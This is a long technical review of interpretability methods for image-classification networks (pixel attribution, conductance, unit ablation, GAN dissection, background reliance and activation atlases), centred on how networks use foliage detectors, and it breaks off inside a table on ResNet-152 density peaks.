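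Occlusion, which Zhou and colleagues used in 2014 to measure receptive fields, tests the pixels directly. The effect of covering a patch p of the image I is the fall in activation:

O(p) = a(I) − a(I with p covered)

Occlusion requires running the network once for every patch position, and the patch adds its own edges and colour to the image. Occlusion can also miss a cause that appears twice. If a photograph contains two similar ferns, covering one may leave the unit's highest activation unchanged.

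Gradient-based saliency needs only one backward pass. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) gives the standard formula for a class score, and a unit's activation can take the score's place:

S[x, y] = Σ |∂a/∂I[x, y, c]|, summed over the three colours c

The gradient map measures how sensitive the activation is to small changes in each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed. The map is also noisy, for the same reasons that plain gradient ascent produces noise. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

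Integrated gradients measures how much each pixel contributes to a detector's response. The program fades the photograph in from a reference image, usually a black one, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's change in value from the reference to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that a black reference gives black pixels no credit, however important they are. Black gaps between leaves would get none, even if a foliage unit depended on the contrast between leaf and shadow.

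*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* questions whether a network's answer should be attributed to individual pixels, because what one pixel means depends on the pixels around it. It instead estimates how much the concepts detected in a hidden layer contributed to the answer.

### Estimating a unit's contribution to a class

Let l be the logit for "toucan", a_i the activation of neuron i in one layer, and g_i the derivative ∂l/∂a_i, the rate at which the logit rises with that activation. For small changes δ_i in the activations, the logit changes by about

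Σ g_i · δ_i

Removing neuron i sets its activation to zero, so δ_i = −a_i and the logit changes by about −g_i · a_i. The neuron's estimated contribution is therefore a_i · g_i, its activation times its gradient.

Suppose a neuron that responds to leaves has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, and one that responds to carpet has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of −1. Their contributions are 0.6 and −0.5, so removing the leaf neuron would lower the toucan logit by an estimated 0.6, and removing the carpet neuron would raise it by an estimated 0.5. The carpet neuron's estimated effect is almost as large as the leaf neuron's, although its activation is only a quarter as large.

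In mixed4b this gives 100,352 products for one photograph and one class. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds them up in two ways:

by position: P[x, y] = Σ a[x, y, z] · g[x, y, z], summed over all units z

by unit: U[z] = Σ a[x, y, z] · g[x, y, z], summed over all positions x, y

The first maps where the evidence for a class lies, and the second ranks the units. Each loses information. In the ranking, a foliage unit that contributes 0.6 around the bird and −0.6 elsewhere totals zero. The same calculation works between two hidden layers if a later unit's activation replaces the logit. For example, it could estimate how much the tree unit in mixed4b contributes to the palm-tree unit in mixed4c.

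Max pooling makes the maps by position noisy because only the largest value in each window receives a gradient. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead shares the gradient in proportion to activation, and also cancels the checkerboard patterns. If a window contains the values 4, 3 and 1 and receives a gradient of 1, the shares are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The contributions, each value times its gradient, change from 4, 0 and 0 to 2, 1.125 and 0.125, so their total falls from 4 to 3.25. The map is smoother, but the shares are no longer the network's true derivatives. In this example, the second neuron gets credit although removing it alone would not change the maximum.

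Grad-CAM is a closely related and widely used method. It averages each unit's gradient over all positions and uses the average ḡ[z] as that unit's weight everywhere:

G[x, y] = max(0, Σ ḡ[z] · a[x, y, z]), summed over all units z

The program then enlarges this map to the size of the photograph, but this adds no detail beyond the layer's grid. Because each unit has one weight for the whole image, Grad-CAM cannot show that leaves count for "toucan" in one place and against it in another. It also omits positions where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it.

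In the last convolutional layer of many networks, including InceptionV1, the two methods agree apart from scale and the removal of negative values. These networks average each unit over all N positions and then calculate each logit as a weighted sum. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, shows that the logit is then exactly the average of separate logits calculated at each position:

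l = (1/N) · Σ (b + Σ w[z] · a[x, y, z])

The outer sum runs over positions and the inner sum over units, with weights w[z] and a constant b. Every neuron of unit z has the same gradient, w[z]/N, so multiplying a neuron's activation by this gradient gives its exact contribution. In mixed4b the product is only an estimate, because five more modules lie between that layer and the average. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that standard methods of this family usually give maps that are noisier and distinguish less well between classes in shallower layers.

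### Where the linear estimate fails

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but removing a unit can be a large change. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses two kinds of error this can result in, one of which is saturation. Suppose a later value depends on a foliage unit's activation y as min(y, 1), which rectified units can produce as 1 − max(0, 1 − y). If y is 2, a small change in y has no effect, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but removing the unit lowers the later value from 1 to 0.

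The estimate can also be too large. If the later value is max(0, y − 1) and y is 1.1, the gradient is 1, so the estimated contribution is 1.1, although the later value is only 0.1.

A different problem is that the estimated contributions of interacting units may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a logit includes the product of a leaf unit and a beak unit, both with an activation of 1. The product adds 1 to the logit, and removing either unit takes that 1 away. The estimate therefore gives each unit a contribution of 1, which is right for removing that unit alone. But the contributions total 2, and removing both units lowers the logit by only 1.

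There is no unique way to divide credit for such a product. If the leaf unit rises from 0 to 1 before the beak unit does, the logit doesn't move until the beak unit rises, so the beak unit gets all the credit. If the order is reversed, the leaf unit gets it all. If they rise together, each gets half. Kavak and Wachinger show that credit depends on the path in this way only when features interact.

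*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges the problem but argues that attribution between neighbouring layers is fairly safe because the relationship between them is almost linear. It also suggests, from experience rather than measurement, that path dependence does not dominate between high-level features and the output.

The gradient also applies only to the photograph that produced it. A foliage unit might add 0.6 to the toucan logit when a large beak is visible, but subtract from it when the photograph shows a green parrot. Concluding that foliage generally supports "toucan" would therefore require attributions from many photographs, and their spread would matter as well as their average.

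### Tracing a decision through hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance to deal with saturation and overshooting. The program fades the photograph in from a black image, as integrated gradients does. At each step it multiplies the change in a hidden neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation, and adds the results:

C_j = ∫ (∂l/∂y_j) · (dy_j/dα) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

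Here α is how far the photograph has faded in, and y_j is the neuron's activation at that point. In the saturation example, y rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 until y reaches 1 and 0 after that, so the conductance is 1, which is the correct effect. In the second example, the conductance is 0.1, which is also correct. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the logits for the photograph and the black image.

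The researchers applied this method to GoogLeNet's layers from mixed3a to mixed5b, which have about 5,500 units. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they removed units with high conductance until the network's answer changed. This took 3.7 units on average, and only three photographs needed more than ten. But ImageNet has many similar classes, so some of these changes may have been from one dog breed to another.

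They also compared conductance with three simpler measures in two tests. The first tested how well each measure correlated with the fall in the logit after removing a unit, using the ten units the measure ranked highest for each photograph. The second tested whether a simple classifier could tell five classes apart using only a few units that the measure picked as important for them.

| Measure | Correlation with effect of removal | Accuracy with 5 units | Accuracy with 20 units |
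|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 47% | 60% |
| Average gradient during the fade | 0.49 | 49% | 73% |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 69% | 88% |

The most important result for concept detectors is that the strength of a unit's response barely predicted how much the network's answer depended on it. A foliage unit could be one of the most active in its layer and hardly affect the answer.

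Activation times gradient best predicted the effect of removing a unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this advantage artificial, because removing one unit is much like measuring a gradient. But this similarity is no drawback for someone who wants to know what would happen without a particular unit. Conductance was better at finding units that identify a class across many photographs.

Some units had high conductance for images from different classes. One was unit 76 in mixed4c, which responds to red regions. A foliage unit could similarly contribute to decisions about birds, frogs and vegetables.

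Conductance was originally slow to calculate. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that a neuron's total conductance equals its integrated gradient, calculated in the hidden layer along the path that the activations follow. Standard software can compute this. Yamauchi and colleagues used a variant to find the units that contributed most to a prediction. Its path is a straight line that starts with every activation in the layer at zero, so it needs no black image.

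A two-step method from *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) can answer both questions about the toucan at once. It first divides a logit among concepts in a hidden layer, then divides each concept's share among the pixels. For one photograph of basketball players, this split the evidence for "basketball" into separate maps for the court, the clothes, the faces and the ball. For the toucan, it might separate the pixels that mattered because they showed leaves from those that mattered because they showed a beak. Under certain assumptions, these maps add up to the ordinary pixel map.

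### Testing attributions without known answers

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. One common test checks whether a map highlights an object that people have outlined. But as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, the network's evidence may lie outside the outline. If a network recognises toucans partly by the leaves around them, an accurate map will highlight the leaves and get a low score.

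Deletion tests avoid this assumption by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how quickly the class score falls. But a photograph with holes is unlike anything in the training set, so the holes themselves may lower the score. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) therefore fills each region with pixels from a matching source image. Its maps did poorly at explaining how a detector recognises AI-made images, but the paper notes that several methods have beaten a random baseline on ordinary object classification.

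Researchers can also build artificial images in which they know which parts carry the information. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses such images to find out which of the indirect tests can be trusted. However, *Feature salience* (2026) warns that the informative parts of artificial images are often also the most conspicuous, so a method that highlighted anything eye-catching would score well. In a fair test of a foliage unit, the informative leaves should stand out no more than the rest of the picture.

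Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 attribution methods on nine measures, using three datasets and two classifiers. Several recent methods use a generative model to replace the straight fade with a curved path through more realistic images. Straightening these paths gave equal or better results, and the choice of reference image mattered more than the path. The best method overall averaged straight fades from several images of random noise, without a generative model. It came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

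These are tests of pixel maps for whole classes, so they are only indirect evidence about attributions to mid-level units. But they suggest that anyone measuring a foliage unit's conductance should repeat the calculation with references other than black.

### Removing units from scene classifiers

Ablation removes a unit and measures the effect directly instead of estimating it. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that units highly selective for one class contributed little to a network's overall accuracy, which suggested that studying such units might be misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately.

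Removing unit 115, which responds to beds, from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

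With 365 classes and 200 test photographs in each, the largest fall in class accuracy after removing a unit will be partly due to chance. The researchers therefore also removed random directions from the same layer, and this lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did.

They also tested whether a unit's IoU scores for visual concepts could predict which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. A simple model learned the relationship from three separately trained copies of AlexNet. On two other copies, it predicted the right class out of 365 for 39% of units. This is good evidence that the labels reflect how the network uses its units, at least on average.

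Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) nevertheless concluded in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network generalises. The two findings are compatible if generalisation means accuracy over all classes, because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Places365. For a given class, they used training photographs to rank the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy, then removed groups of units and tested the network on other photographs. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

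| Units kept | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives equal weight to ski resorts and other scenes, which makes the losses look smaller than they are. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Without the four units it recognises about 28%, and without the 20 it recognises about 7%.

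The result for ski resorts held for other classes too. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points. The units with the clearest labels also tended to be important to many classes.

Compared with a label, this is stronger evidence that the network uses a tree unit to classify scenes. But the table gives only the combined effect of removing the units for trees, snow, mountains and houses, so it doesn't show how much the tree unit contributed. Adversarial examples give some further support. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the same four units responded less, and units for beds, heads and sofas responded more.

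### Switching trees off and on in image generators

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The generator's units can also match concepts, such as trees, but they act before the image exists, so they help to produce trees instead of detecting them. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for units whose activations overlapped with trees in the finished images, then switched those units off and on.

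In experiments published in 2020, Bau and colleagues used a generator trained on photographs of churches. In a layer of 512 units, they set the 20 that best matched trees to zero. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The generator had apparently computed parts of the buildings that were not visible in the original images.

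To measure the effect in both directions, *GAN Dissection* compares an image x_on, in which the program forces a set of units to a high value, with an image x_off, in which it sets them to zero:

effect = average of s(x_on) − average of s(x_off)

Here s is the share of pixels that a separate model labels as trees, and the averages run over many images and positions. Trees added in this way looked different in different places and fitted their surroundings. Choosing units by a search for the largest effect removed more trees than choosing those with the highest IoU, so the units that best match a concept are not always the ones that do most to produce it.

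The effect also depended on the rest of the scene. When the researchers switched on 20 door units, doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. Later layers suppressed the signal there. In a generator of conference rooms, removing the units for people or curtains erased most of them, but removing the units for tables or chairs only made them smaller or sparser.

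These experiments show that a small group of units can control whether trees appear. A classifier has a different task, so it may not use its own tree units in the same way. But the experiments make it more plausible that a match between a unit and a concept can reflect a causal role.

### When ablation misleads

A unit can matter even if removing it changes nothing. AlexNet's conv5 has six units that count as tree detectors, and some may be redundant. Suppose a later value depends on two of them as min(1, t₁ + t₂), and both have an activation of 1. Removing either has no effect, but removing both takes the value from 1 to 0. Activation times gradient is also zero for each, so the two methods can give the same wrong answer. Conductance would give each unit 0.5 if their activations rose together from 0.

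Training can increase this redundancy. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout in conv5, which switched off a random half of the layer's units at each step. This lowered the network's accuracy by only 2%, but removing any single unit afterwards did much less damage to accuracy on individual classes, because dropout had spread the information across the layer. A researcher who removed one foliage unit at a time from such a network might wrongly conclude that it did not use foliage.

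Removing groups of units helps with redundancy but increases the risk of creating activations that never occur in normal use. Zero is an ordinary value for a single rectified unit, but a photograph of a forest might never produce zero in one tree unit while the other five respond strongly. Accuracy might then fall because later layers were not trained on that combination, even if the missing evidence was unimportant. Keeping only 20 of 512 units is a much more extreme case.

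Removing random units is a useful control. In the 2018 experiments on AlexNet, removing the ten most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. Having fewer units therefore doesn't by itself explain the drop. The control is imperfect because the random units' activations may have been close to zero on those photographs anyway.

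A better replacement value might come from a matching photograph. To test a foliage unit on a photograph of a toucan among leaves, a researcher could set the unit to the activation it has when the same bird sits on a bare branch. This is similar to filling a deleted image region with pixels from a matching image. The value would be within the unit's normal range, though its combination with the other units' activations could still be unusual.

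Ablation also doesn't show which of a unit's responses mattered. If a polysemantic unit responds to both foliage and knitted wool, removing it might reduce accuracy on the class "cardigan" without showing whether the network uses the unit to recognise plants.

### Foliage as background evidence

A network that uses foliage to recognise birds or insects should do worse when their backgrounds change. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested this reliance using ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, including birds, insects, reptiles and vehicles. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. Because both versions involve cutting and pasting, the difference in accuracy between them mainly measures the effect of the background.

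A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 82.3% accurate with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% accurate with random ones. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. For networks trained only on the nine classes, it ranged from 13 to 22 points.

Backgrounds contain more information than the ImageNet networks seem to use. Networks trained on backgrounds alone recognised the class in about 40% to 50% of photographs, compared with 11% by guessing. But networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 12% to 21% when they were tested on backgrounds alone. So a network doesn't necessarily rely on a useful clue just because the photographs contain it.

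Some individual effects were also much larger than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that made a network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. For about 35% of images, networks trained on the nine-class photographs needed the background to predict the correct class. Training with random backgrounds made a network much less dependent on them, but less accurate on the original photographs.

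Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how closely the background was related to the object. They used image-editing software to remove the object from each of 1,137 photographs, then pasted in objects from ImageNet classes that ranged from very similar to very different. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy fell steadily as the object and background became less related, by a total of about 9 to 19 points. The fall came mainly from natural scenes. In scenes connected with people, an unrelated object was more often easier to recognise. The researchers suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations because they look more alike.

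Six representative networks lost about 12 to 16 points of accuracy when objects appeared on plain or noisy backgrounds. With the object removed, the networks still classified the missing object correctly, from 1,000 possible classes, in 13.3% of cases on average.

Karjauv found a similar effect at individual positions. He covered the labelled object, then calculated a class prediction for each cell of the final grid. For ResNet-50, at least one background cell still gave the correct class in 28.7% of photographs, compared with 34.5% before the object was covered. The test is lenient because one correct cell is enough, but the object was no longer there to provide the evidence.

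The background can matter even when the task is to recognise plants. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested networks trained on agricultural photographs, using patches that showed mostly background. Average accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 91.1% on a dataset of weeds and crops. It fell from 93.4% to 70.2% on another dataset, and much further on most of the others. The networks may have learned to recognise the soil or lighting in which each kind of plant usually appeared, although a patch that is mostly background can still include part of a leaf.

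These experiments change images, not units, so they don't establish that foliage units are responsible for the effect. Natural backgrounds also include sky, soil, water and blur. A more direct test would be to photograph the same bird among leaves and against a plain wall, then classify both photographs before and after removing a group of foliage units. If the logit for the bird fell only for the leafy photograph, and removing random units had no such effect, the network would very probably be using the foliage units to treat foliage as evidence of the bird.

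## What does a map of many activations show about the middle layers?

An activation atlas arranges a large sample of a layer's activation vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together, and fills the map with optimised images. Researchers don't have to choose a unit or class first, as they usually do for attribution and ablation. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the technique in 2019 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, using InceptionV1. They compare units to letters and common combinations of units to words. The alphabet is enough to write English, but words give a much better idea of what people can express with it.

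### Building an atlas

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network up to one layer, such as mixed4c.
2. Choose one position at random in each image, avoiding the edges, and record its activation vector. In mixed4c this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers.
3. Use an algorithm called UMAP to assign each vector a point on a flat map.
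4. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Optimise an image for each average vector.
6. Estimate each vector's contribution to every class's logit as activation times gradient. Average these contributions over the cell and label the cell with the class it supports most.

Each vector in the sample comes from a single position in a photograph, so a photograph of a toucan in a tree might contribute a vector from the leaves, the beak or the sky. Leaves can therefore have their own place on the map, even though no photograph has the label "leaf".

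UMAP finds each vector's nearest neighbours in the original 512-dimensional space, then arranges the points on the plane so that neighbours stay close together. An older method, t-SNE, has a similar aim and can replace it. Both put much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping distant points the right distance apart.

*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the mixed4c map, uses 100,000 vectors. It compares them by angle and ignores their length, so faint and vivid leaves can land together if they activate the same units in the same proportions. It moves extreme outliers to the edge of the map, divides the map into 20×20 cells, which hold 250 vectors each on average, and omits any cell with ten or fewer. If a kind of moss appeared at one position in 20,000, the sample would contain about five examples, too few for a cell to be shown if it held nothing else.

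### Matching a combination of units

The usual objective for a direction v is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the optimised image produces. The dot product rewards activity in the units that v contains, but it doesn't penalise activity in other units. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply it by a power of the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point the same way:

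score = (h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)^n

Suppose a layer had only two units, one for leaf texture and one for fur, and the target was (1, 0), which is leaf texture alone.

| Activation vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Modified score, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The plain dot product ranks the first image higher, although that image activates the fur unit more than the leaf unit. The modified score ranks the second image higher, which activates only the leaf unit. The notebook uses n = 4, which lowers the first image's score to about 0.39 and leaves the second's at 2.5.

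The notebook also whitens the activations, which means rescaling the space to correct for units that are usually strong or tend to rise together. Carter and colleagues found that this can improve the images but say they don't fully understand why.

### Leaf cells are not leaf units

Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows part of the mixed4c atlas and describes it as containing "detectors for different types of leaves and plants". Each of these detectors is a cell in the atlas. A cell is an average of many activation vectors and may involve dozens of units, so the atlas is not evidence that mixed4c has a separate unit for each type of leaf.

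Two neighbouring leaf cells could involve almost the same units in slightly different proportions. A single unit could also contribute to both a leaf cell and a knitted-wool cell on the other side of the map. The image in a cell doesn't show which units are responsible. To find them, a researcher could list the units whose average activation in the cell is furthest above their average over the whole layer. Those units would need the same tests of selectivity and use as any other supposed plant detector.

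### The plant region of mixed4c

The mixed4c atlas has regions for many things that are not ImageNet classes. Animal heads are in the top left. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below them, followed by legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually changes to beaches and water. Other regions show plants, text, people and round fruit, with the fruit arranged mostly by colour.

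The class labels suggest how later layers might use these combinations. Water cells support "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", although their images show no animals. The published description of the leaf region mentions cucumbers, spider webs and harvestmen, which are all ImageNet classes and so are probably the labels of some of its cells. If so, the region supports a plant product and two things that people often photograph among plants. This fits the evidence that networks use natural backgrounds to recognise objects.

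Individual labels are less reliable than the general pattern. Carter and colleagues warn that the labels are somewhat chaotic in some parts of mixed4c, because activations this early in the network have only a small and inconsistent effect on the logits. The labels are also based on averages, so opposite effects in different photographs could cancel out.

Within the plant region, the researchers traced a path from sharp foliage to blurred foliage. They suggest that blur could help the network judge an object's size. A close-up of a small insect usually has a blurred background, while a photograph of a larger animal, such as a monkey, is more likely to show sharp leaves. This is plausible, but the path shows only that blur affects the activations. Later layers might ignore the difference. One could test this by pasting a cut-out insect onto sharp and blurred versions of the same foliage and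 comparing the logits for insects and monkeys.

They found similar paths for the number and size of fruits, the number of people, and the change from water to beach to rocky cliff. They drew each path after seeing the map. They acknowledge that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth in the original 512-dimensional space. Two leaf cells that touch on the map could be further apart in that space than two that don't.

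### Cabbage, sandbars and mammals across layers

Atlases of different layers show how the evidence for a class becomes more specific in later layers. For "cabbage", the researchers compared the cells that contributed most in three layers. Those in mixed3b show patterns that are not specific to cabbage. Those in mixed4c clearly resemble leaves, but the leaves could belong to almost any plant. Those in mixed5b show leaves curving into a ball, as in a head of cabbage.

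This progression is partly due to the larger receptive fields of later layers, which can cover a whole cabbage. The comparison doesn't show that the leaf cells in mixed4c feed the cabbage cells in mixed5b, because both groups were selected for their effect on the same logit. Attribution from one layer to the other would provide more direct evidence.

For the class "sandbar", sand and water occupy separate cells in mixed4c, and both strongly support the class. In mixed5b, one cell combines them. Carter and colleagues describe this as a new concept formed from old ones. A simpler explanation is that a position in mixed5b covers both the sand and the water, so its vector includes responses to each. The optimised image would then show both even if no later unit responded specifically to their combination.

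A researcher could distinguish these explanations by measuring how a mixed5b unit responds to sand alone, water alone and the two together. If the unit responded only when both were present, it would represent their combination rather than the sum of separate responses to sand and water.

Larger regions also divide from one layer to the next. The mixed4a atlas has a vague area for mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people occupy separate areas, with some fruit and other food between them. From mixed4c to mixed4e, the regions narrow into what the article calls peninsulas, each with more specific content. UMAP arranges each layer separately, so the same concept can appear in a different place on every map, and the researchers had to match the regions by eye. The position of fruit between animals and people may therefore not be meaningful.

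### Atlases of a single class

A class activation atlas contains only vectors that support one class. Carter and colleagues describe two ways to select them. The first keeps vectors that support the chosen class more than any other, which can include weak evidence such as backgrounds. The second keeps vectors that contribute strongly to the class, even if they support another class more. It would keep fish in an atlas for "snorkel", for example, because fish often appear with snorkellers. The researchers usually got better maps of these smaller samples from t-SNE than from UMAP.

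The atlas for "artichoke" has some cells that show the plant's overlapping leafy texture at many sizes and others that show purple flowers, presumably artichoke blossoms. Both kinds of cell support the class but look very different, so a single optimised image for "artichoke" could easily omit one.

Other classes combine objects with their surroundings. The "red fox" atlas contains pointed ears and white snouts, but also woods and snow. The "ibex" atlas contains horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. In mixed4d, the evidence for "fireboat" includes windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, so windows alone would not distinguish the two classes.

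All these selections rely on the linear estimate of a vector's contribution, so a cell showing trees in the red fox atlas doesn't establish that removing the trees would make the network stop labelling a fox as a red fox.

### Pasting patches into photographs

Some of the atlas's predictions are easy to test with real photographs. To compare two similar classes, the researchers arranged vectors from left to right by which class they supported more, and used t-SNE to group similar ones vertically. The map for "grey whale" and "great white shark" showed something like a baseball on the shark side. The researchers suspected that the network used the same features to detect a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

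Pasting a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Enlarging the baseball changed the answer to "baseball". Another map suggested that features for steam locomotives helped the network to identify a scuba diver's metal air tank. A third suggested that noodles made the network more likely to choose "wok" over "frying pan", though pasting noodles beside a frying pan had a weaker effect.

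The researchers tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images from the relevant classes. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five images. This rose to about half when the researchers chose the most effective size and the best corner for each image. They also compared the patches with random noise, because a patch might work just by covering evidence for the original class.

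The baseball test is good evidence that the maps can reveal visual features that influence the network's answers. Nobody had to know about the confusion between baseballs and sharks beforehand, and the test used ordinary pictures that people had chosen for their meaning. The test doesn't show that one cell or one unit caused the change, because a baseball alters activations throughout the network. Carter and colleagues also caution that many comparisons yield no effective patch and that they tested only one network. Patches that a program optimises to fool a network work much more reliably.

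None of the featured patches tests the plant region. A comparable experiment could start with two birds whose comparison map shows leaves only on the first bird's side. The researcher would paste leaves into photographs of the second bird and, as a control, paste in cloth of the same size, colour and brightness. If only the leaves changed the network's answer, this would support the prediction that the network uses leaves as evidence for the first bird.

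### Are the regions real clusters?

A region that looks like an island on the map may not be a separate group in the original space. The sample and the grid also affect what appears. Carter and colleagues used a million activation vectors but found that 100,000 were often enough. More vectors won't help, though, if the photographs rarely show the concept. An atlas made from street scenes would have a different plant region from one made from ImageNet.

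Large grid cells can hide differences between the vectors they average. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0), from ferns, and half are (0, 4), from bark, their average is (2, 2). The optimised image might then show a fern-covered trunk, although no photograph in the cell contained one. Smaller cells reduce this risk but contain fewer vectors, so rare images have more influence on the average.

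The projection is a more serious problem. The mathematics is clearest for t-SNE, which turns the distance d_ij between points i and j into a measure of how likely j is to be a neighbour of i:

p(j given i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The sum runs over all the other points, and t-SNE sets the scale σ_i so that each point has roughly a fixed number of neighbours. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the map stays the same.

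Suppose the squared distance is 1 between two leaf vectors or two fur vectors, and 4 between a leaf vector and a fur vector. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances change from 1 and 2 to about 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. The groups go from clearly separate to barely separate, but t-SNE draws the same map for both sets of distances.

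Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a perfectly clustered map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They made such a dataset from measurements of real cells, and its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the original data. UMAP also drew similar clusters for the two datasets, though in different positions. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE does separate groups that are sufficiently far apart, but it is difficult to infer a gap in the data from a gap on the map.

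t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that it can't draw one point extremely far from all the others, however unusual that point is. In their experiments, it often placed outliers among ordinary points. A rare kind of activation could therefore appear beside common foliage activations on a t-SNE atlas without being similar to them.

The maps can also split a real group. *TopoMap* (2020) shows t-SNE scattering pieces of one connected group across the layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) reports that UMAP can give different results when run twice with the same settings, and shows an example in which one class appears to cut another in two. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compared the two methods on resampled data and found that distances on the map varied much more from sample to sample with UMAP, and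 that t-SNE generally preserved neighbourhoods better.

Two separate leaf regions in an atlas could therefore belong to the same group, and the gap between leaves and fruit could be an artefact. The images are still some evidence that nearby vectors are similar, because averaging unrelated vectors would be less likely to produce a clear picture of leaves. A researcher could strengthen this evidence by measuring distances in the original space, or by making several maps from different samples and checking which vectors remain neighbours.

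### Looking for groups without flattening the space

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) took InceptionV1's activation vectors at one position in each of 300,000 images and sorted them by length into 70 overlapping ranges. Within each range, a clustering algorithm grouped vectors that were close together in the original space. The program then drew each cluster as a dot and joined two dots if their clusters shared any vectors.

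In mixed4c, this produced a graph with two branches, one for animal legs and one for human faces. The branches met at a cluster of 381 vectors whose most common classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". The photographs of rugby players and elephants contained both legs and faces. In UMAP and t-SNE maps made with the atlas's main settings, the same vectors were scattered across the whole layout.

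To check that the branches were real, Rathore and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding part of the space. The vectors from the two branches formed groups distinguishable from their neighbours. This supports the claim that the branches are real, although the researchers chose them from many structures that depend on the clustering settings. Sorting vectors by length separates weak responses from strong ones, whereas the atlas notebook ignores length. The two methods may disagree partly because they define similarity differently.

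In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) looked for clusters in ResNet-152, again without a flat map. They took 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes, estimated how densely other photographs surrounded each one, and treated peaks in density as clusters. They merged two peaks if the dip between them was small enough to be due to chance.

| Layer of ResNet-152 | Density peaks |
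|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly for light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two large peaks, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
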